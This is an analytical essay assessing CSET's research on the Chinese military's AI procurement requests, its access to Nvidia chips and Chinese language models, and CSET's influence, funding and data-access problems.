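In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied requests for proposals (RFPs) rather than contract winners. Their dataset has more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from the same two years. They translated the RFPs with a language model, read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese text of those they analyzed. This first study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They left most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later papers.

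One unit wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted software to collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and use them to make deepfakes. A third asked for a security system with over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of smart translation glasses. Many requests were about finding ships and submarines, which Probasco and colleagues see as an attempt to counter American advantages at sea. Others were for forecasts of tides, waves and fog, which any navy needs.

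Most of the budgets were small, and buyers often wanted results within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out prototypes and doesn't expect every project to succeed. That seems plausible, especially as they found no requests for major weapons systems. A request for an ambitious system may therefore lead only to a demonstration.

CSET chose not to count the requests by task or technique, because many are vague or combine several. Readers therefore can't tell whether the "persistent focus" it describes on maritime awareness means 5 percent of the requests or 50. They also can't check the Chinese originals, the way they can with CSET's translations. The requests are no longer online, and CSET omits citations to them because they are sensitive, though it invites questions.

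Some of the requests are also ambiguous in Chinese. The word *mubiao* (目标) can mean a target to attack or simply an object that a sensor detects, so a request for "space target detection" might be about destroying satellites or tracking them. In some of the space requests, "algorithm" could mean AI or ordinary orbital calculations. Probasco and colleagues say that they included doubtful cases. That is reasonable in a search for possible threats, but it may overstate how many of the requests are for AI weapons.

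The three researchers say the RFPs "do not reveal whether the proposals produced workable solutions that were adopted". CSET is less cautious in its *Letter from the Director* (2026), which says the center is using the PLA's contracting records "to assess what China is going to do" before it happens. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarizes a Foreign Affairs essay by the same researchers, reports that the PLA is already testing AI for ship tracking and target acquisition. Some of the requests presumably led to tests, but the requests alone can't show which ones did.

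### American chips and Chinese models

In April 2026, two of these researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, used the notices to argue for tighter export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes two ways American compute (the chips and processing power used to train and run AI) can reach the PLA. The PLA can obtain the chips itself, or use Chinese models trained on them.

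McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of RFPs for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips for research that would also use models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July 2024, a PLA unit wanted to rent time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia chips. Many other notices required Chinese technology. They acknowledge that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from their data.

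Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China doesn't need them to build its military. He has a commercial interest in the question. PLA units kept asking for the chips in their RFPs, which is strong evidence against his claim that the PLA can't rely on them, at least for research. The RFPs are much weaker evidence that China needs the chips. Reuters reported in October 2025 that PLA affiliates were also seeking and using chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which may be worse but give the PLA an alternative (Taipei Times, 2025).

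The evidence now includes a purchase as well as requests. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reported for Reuters that a university with deep ties to the PLA had bought the chips in October 2026. The United States had begun allowing licensed sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, but this university was on an export blacklist. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, reported that a US congressional commission concluded in November 2026 that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's best chips and that export controls were keeping it behind.

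Export controls are unlikely to keep every small order from the PLA. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, whereas companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. The stronger argument for the controls is that if a shortage of chips slows down China's commercial labs, the PLA will have to wait longer for better models. McFaul and Bresnick believe that China's best models come from these labs, not the government, and they have seen RFPs for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. How much a delay matters depends on the task. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek model for tasks including translation, document drafting and the analysis of flight paths. A model a year behind the best may be good enough for translation and drafting.

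Other researchers have found similar notices. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters also reviewed procurement notices but could not verify all of Jamestown's. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), two House committees found an October 2024 notice for models from the Chinese developer Zhipu to run on a military office network, and a July notice for a DeepSeek model on a cyber range, where personnel practice attacking and defending computers. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice for a cyber range with the same two requirements, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The two cyber-range notices may concern the same project, so counting them as separate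 evidence would be risky. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

American models may be helping China's military more directly. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported in July that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defense, a practice that chip controls would do little to prevent.

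McFaul and Bresnick promised a full study of the PLA's purchases of language models and said findings from their ongoing work would follow "in the coming months". The study had not yet appeared on CSET's list of new reports in early October 2026. CSET's public evidence so far is a handful of examples, which show that the PLA wants these models for many purposes but not how many it has bought.

### From buying AI to using it well

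A request for proposals (RFP) shows that a military wants a system, but not whether it will buy the system, field it or use it well. Suppose a PLA unit publishes an RFP for software that identifies submarines from sonar data. It may get no good bids. If it does sign a contract, the software may work on the supplier's recordings but not in the noisier waters around Taiwan. If the navy installs it anyway, crews may ignore it after too many false alarms, or trust it too much and pursue whales it has misidentified as submarines.

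CSET has good evidence that the PLA wants AI and some evidence that it buys it, but procurement notices are much less informative about what happens after a purchase. Some analysts are more confident about deployment. Mulvenon (2025) told a Senate committee that there was "ample open-source evidence" that the PLA was already deploying AI throughout its military. He may be right, since drones and surveillance systems with some AI are already common, but procurement notices alone would not establish it.

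The best CSET evidence on the later stages comes from Chinese experts. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare. These experts worried that the PLA lacked good military data, secure networks, and adequate ways to test AI systems, and that commanders might not be able to trust the results. These are mostly problems of fielding AI and using it well, and buying more software won't necessarily solve them. Military data is especially hard for China to get because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

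Chinese experts can exaggerate their country's weaknesses, for example to win funding for their research. The articles also predate the rapid improvement in Chinese models since 2024, which may have eased some of the technical problems, though a better language model doesn't supply sonar recordings of American submarines or protect a network from attack. Some of the concerns appear to persist, since PLA units were still asking in the RFPs for ways to combine data from different sensors, secure their networks and test their algorithms.

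Another difficulty is that the PLA's officers would have to decide when an AI system is wrong. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA is particularly interested in AI systems that support decisions because it doesn't trust those officers' judgment. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, writes that the PLA has long promised in its own newspaper that AI will not replace commanders, and doubts that it can keep the promise. If officers come to defer to the software, the PLA may make decisions faster without making them better.

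## How have Washington and Beijing responded to CSET's work?

CSET has influenced US policy most directly through staff who went on to work in government. Jason Matheny, the founding director, joined the White House in 2021 as a deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, and left in 2022 to run RAND, a research organization that works largely for the government. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became senior director for technology on the National Security Council staff. Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's main papers on chips, joined the same staff and later advised the commerce secretary. Ben Buchanan went from CSET's cybersecurity project to the White House science office and later became special adviser on AI.

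In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Khan had argued for controls on the tools while at CSET, so CSET's people probably helped shape the policy, but they didn't start it. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party traces the approach to 2019. That year, when CSET had only just opened, the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China.

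More recently, Ngor Luong, who co-wrote CSET's study of Chinese guidance funds, moved to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and was a senior policy analyst there by March 2026. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) argued that China's cheap, downloadable models attract users, whose use helps improve the models, which then attract more users. That November, two House committees also described open models as a deliberate Chinese strategy for winning global market share. Counting citations of CSET would miss any influence it has through people who move into government.

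People also move from government to CSET. Alan Estevez ran the Commerce Department's export controls under Biden. According to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he gave the keynote at its first spring symposium and then joined its new advisory board.

Testimony is easier to document. In 2025 Helen Toner told a House Judiciary subcommittee about the role of trade secrets in American AI, and William Hannas told the Senate's small business committee about Chinese technology transfer. An invitation shows that somebody on a committee wanted a witness's views on the record, but it is much weaker evidence that the committee acted on them.

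### Who cites CSET?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, cited CSET's work on foreign talent and on chips in its final report of March 2021. The commission was hardly an outside judge of CSET's work. Matheny was one of its 15 members, and its chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is now a CSET donor.

CSET also claims influence beyond being cited. In the annual report, it says its study of Chinese military contracts "informed congressional oversight efforts" on chip exports to China and its advice is "directly informing" Pentagon policy on AI. It doesn't name a letter, hearing or directive to support either claim. Both could be true, since private briefings leave little public record, but outsiders can't check them.

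Recent work by the House Select Committee on the CCP gives some idea of how much to discount the first claim. In January 2026 its chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, wrote to the commerce secretary about Nvidia's technical help for DeepSeek, whose models the PLA uses. *Moolenaar* (2026), a committee release, presents the letter as evidence that exported chips can end up serving China's military. CSET had just this sort of oversight in mind, but the research on PLA procurement cited in SpaceDaily's account of the letter came from the Jamestown Foundation, not CSET.

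None of the 72 endnotes in the committee's April 2026 report cites CSET. The report covers chips, chipmaking equipment and the copying of American models, all of which CSET has studied. The committee used the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, for comparisons of American and Chinese chip production. It used MERICS for China's dependence on foreign design software, ChinaTalk for the gray market in American models, and Jamestown for the PLA's use of DeepSeek.

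The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that capabilities China acquires by fraud "are systematically absorbed into" military, intelligence and public security programs, and cited the Jamestown Foundation for more examples. But Jamestown's summary says Chinese institutions still disagree about how useful DeepSeek is to the PLA, with some powerful ones in favor and others skeptical. The committee's word "systematically" omits that disagreement. The committee would probably have omitted caveats from a CSET finding too, because it was making a case for legislation.

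### The military research in Congress

CSET's study of PLA contract awards received more attention in Washington than most think-tank reports. The Wall Street Journal covered it as an exclusive, and in October 2025 CSET held a conference, "China's AI Leap", based partly on it. CSET lists the conference among the study's achievements, which is slightly circular, since CSET organized it. But Moolenaar, who chairs the relevant committee, chose to give the keynote, which is some evidence of interest in the work.

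The annual report gave Congress a less balanced account than the study did. In the study's executive summary, CSET writes that state-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing PLA ties "continue to lead" the military's AI purchasing. The annual report omits this and instead quotes a passage from the researchers' op-ed, in which they call military-civil fusion a reality and warn of the consequences if American policy doesn't adapt. A congressional aide who read only the annual report could easily conclude that start-ups now dominate the PLA's suppliers.

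CSET took a more openly political step on April 20, 2026, when it published Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick's case for limiting China's access to American compute. The House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to discuss a package of bills on chips and chipmaking tools two days later. The timing also mattered because the White House had opened a path for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip in December and might have put chip restrictions up for negotiation at a summit with Xi Jinping in May.

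McFaul and Bresnick asked only whether American compute would help the PLA. They declined to assess any particular bill, and they set aside the economic trade-offs and the effect of controls on China's efforts to make its own chips. That is a sensible scope for a short article, but they concluded that tighter restrictions may cost industry something while inaction "risks far graver consequences" for national security. They could not know that without weighing what they had set aside. If controls speed up China's own chip industry, for example, restriction could also harm security considerably. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the PLA would benefit from more American compute.

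The article's effect is unclear. That same month, the House China committee asked Congress to pass six bills, including one that would require licenses for advanced chips and another that would let the Commerce Department control cloud access to them. According to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, the US government issued rules in November to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia. CSET had published an example of a PLA unit trying to rent Nvidia chips, but the committee based its case on reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were using data centers in Southeast Asia, and those reports would have been enough to justify a rule.

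### The November 2026 House report

On November 20, 2026, the House China and Homeland Security committees published a joint report, mainly about American companies. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a summary of the investigation from the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes how Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have entered American consumer products. Airbnb, for instance, uses a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support.

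As supporting evidence, the committees listed several PLA notices that named Chinese models, besides those for a cyber range and an office network. In January 2026 the PLA wanted servers for a command system that would work with both DeepSeek and Qwen. In May it required four families of Chinese models to run on a military network without internet access, and in July it sought a model to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.

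It is unclear whether the committees got this from CSET. IANS doesn't mention CSET in its detailed account of the notices. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the findings came from hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories and briefings from the companies. The foreword by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also refers to a growing body of "public and government research", but names only a September advisory from three US security agencies.

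CSET last published findings on the PLA's use of language models in April 2026, but the committees cited notices from May and July. CSET could have shared those notices privately, but it seems more likely that committee staff or another research group found them by searching the same kinds of public records.

The committees also drew a different conclusion from similar evidence. McFaul and Bresnick argued for keeping chips from China, while the House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The notices give the chairmen's proposal little support. The PLA running Qwen on an isolated network would not show that Qwen is dangerous on an American company's servers, just as the PLA using a Chinese word processor would not make that software dangerous. The chairmen make better arguments when they warn that Chinese models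 may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, that American companies may come to depend on them, and that attackers can cheaply strip the safeguards from the most capable ones.

The committees were more careful about another military connection. People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees took this as a sign of a channel linking Zhipu to the unit, but only with "moderate confidence", and they did not say what the visitors discussed.

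The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission also used procurement records in its annual report, released two days earlier. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) summarizes the findings. According to Newtalk, the records ran from 2019 to 2025 and listed chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. CSET's studies don't cover that whole period, so the commission probably had at least one other source.

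Congress can now get findings like CSET's from several other sources, including Jamestown and WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. CSET was an early user of this method, in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021).

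Several groups reached similar results, which makes it more likely that the PLA wants American chips and Chinese models. Their agreement is weaker evidence of how many it gets, because they could all mistake a notice for a delivery that never happened.

### Who pays for CSET?

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $55 million to launch CSET in 2019 and tens of millions more in 2021. One of Open Philanthropy's priorities is reducing the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Toner worked there before she helped set up CSET.

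In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a network of AI advisers in Washington. The article was mainly about congressional and agency fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, run by Remco Zwetsloot, formerly of CSET. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing attention away from present harms and toward speculative disasters, and that the rules it favored could benefit leading AI companies. That December Politico reported that RAND, by then led by Matheny, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI in the same year that it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

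CSET says it takes money only from donors who "respect our commitment to intellectual independence". Any think tank would say the same, so this doesn't answer the criticism. A better answer, at least for the China work, is that it's hard to say which way Open Philanthropy's concerns would push the findings. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might want to play down China's progress, so that Washington feels free to regulate American companies, or play it up, to justify controls on chips. CSET's staff have published arguments for both policies. The criticism has more force when applied to CSET's choice of topics. One donor launched the center out of an interest in advanced AI, so CSET was always likely to find that the subject deserved a great deal of attention.

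Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, isn't on CSET's list of donors for that year under either name. The list covers gifts made in 2025, so it doesn't show whether CSET was still spending earlier grants.

| Amount given in 2025 | Donors |
|---|---|
| $1 million or more | Google.org, Craig Falls |
| $100,000–$999,999 | Hewlett Foundation, Smith Richardson Foundation, NobleReach Foundation, Eric Schmidt |
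| $15,000–$99,999 | Leidos, Forterra, Apple |
| $1,000–$14,999 | Nvidia, Richard Danzig, Joel Farquhar, Bockus Brown Family Foundation |

Nvidia is the most striking donor because CSET has argued for chip restrictions that the company opposes. McFaul and Bresnick even named its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and disputed his public statements. But a gift of less than $15,000 was never likely to buy CSET's agreement, so this criticism is poor evidence of how CSET would treat a donor who gave a hundred times as much.

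Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, is a donor on that scale, and Google could gain a little from the restrictions. The House China committee argued in April that every H200 sold to China uses up scarce memory and packaging capacity. It also noted reports that Google was among the companies pressing the chipmaker Micron for all the memory it could supply. Leidos and Forterra sell to the US military, which may spend more on AI if it believes the PLA is doing so.

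None of this shows that a donor changed a finding, though it would help if CSET said what each gift was for. Readers can check the evidence for most of its studies, and that matters more than the donor list. The PLA requests are the exception. CSET withholds the citations for those, so readers have to rely more on its good faith.

### Beijing restricts the data

Beijing has responded by making this kind of research harder. In the spring of 2023, foreign subscribers began to lose access to Chinese databases. Wind, a financial data company, stopped giving some of them information from company registries. CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, suspended foreign access to theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, among other things.

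In May 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank reports had helped bring this about. *Silicon Twist*, CSET's 2022 study of AI chips in PLA orders, had alarmed Chinese officials, as had the center's Chinese Talent Program Tracker, an online catalog of state recruitment programs. Some officials complained that think tanks were mining open data to justify a hard line on China.

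CSET was probably one of several causes. China had been tightening control of its data for years, and widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of documents and data. In 2018, before CSET existed, it had also become secretive about the Thousand Talents Plan after American investigators took an interest in it. The officials' alarm suggests that they found the reports damaging, but not necessarily accurate, since a government may hide embarrassing data even if foreigners have misinterpreted it.

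CSET replied in TIME that less data would favor exaggeration. Its own work supports this, because without the Finance Ministry's published accounts it could not have shown that the popular figure of $70 billion for Chinese state spending on AI research was far too high. But the officials also had a point. CSET has since used open procurement notices to argue for tighter chip controls, which is a hard line by most definitions. Closing the data would protect China from that argument, but it would also leave future exaggerations like the $70 billion figure uncorrected.

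A good deal of material is still available. CSET's later military studies draw on notices from 2023 onward, after the restrictions began, and the House committees found some from July 2026. Researchers can also buy data from companies such as WireScreen. But the requests for proposals that CSET studied are no longer online, so a notice found once may not be available later.

The loss of registry data may matter more than it seems. A procurement notice names the company that won a contract, while a registry can show who owns it, which helps reveal hidden state ties among CSET's "nontraditional" vendors. CSET could still trace the state ties of a prominent drone maker like Sichuan Tengden without a registry, but the registry may be the only source for a smaller company that nobody has written about.

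The restrictions also make trends harder to interpret. If the PLA publishes fewer requests for submarine-detection software next year, it may have lost interest, already bought what it needed, or decided to stop advertising.
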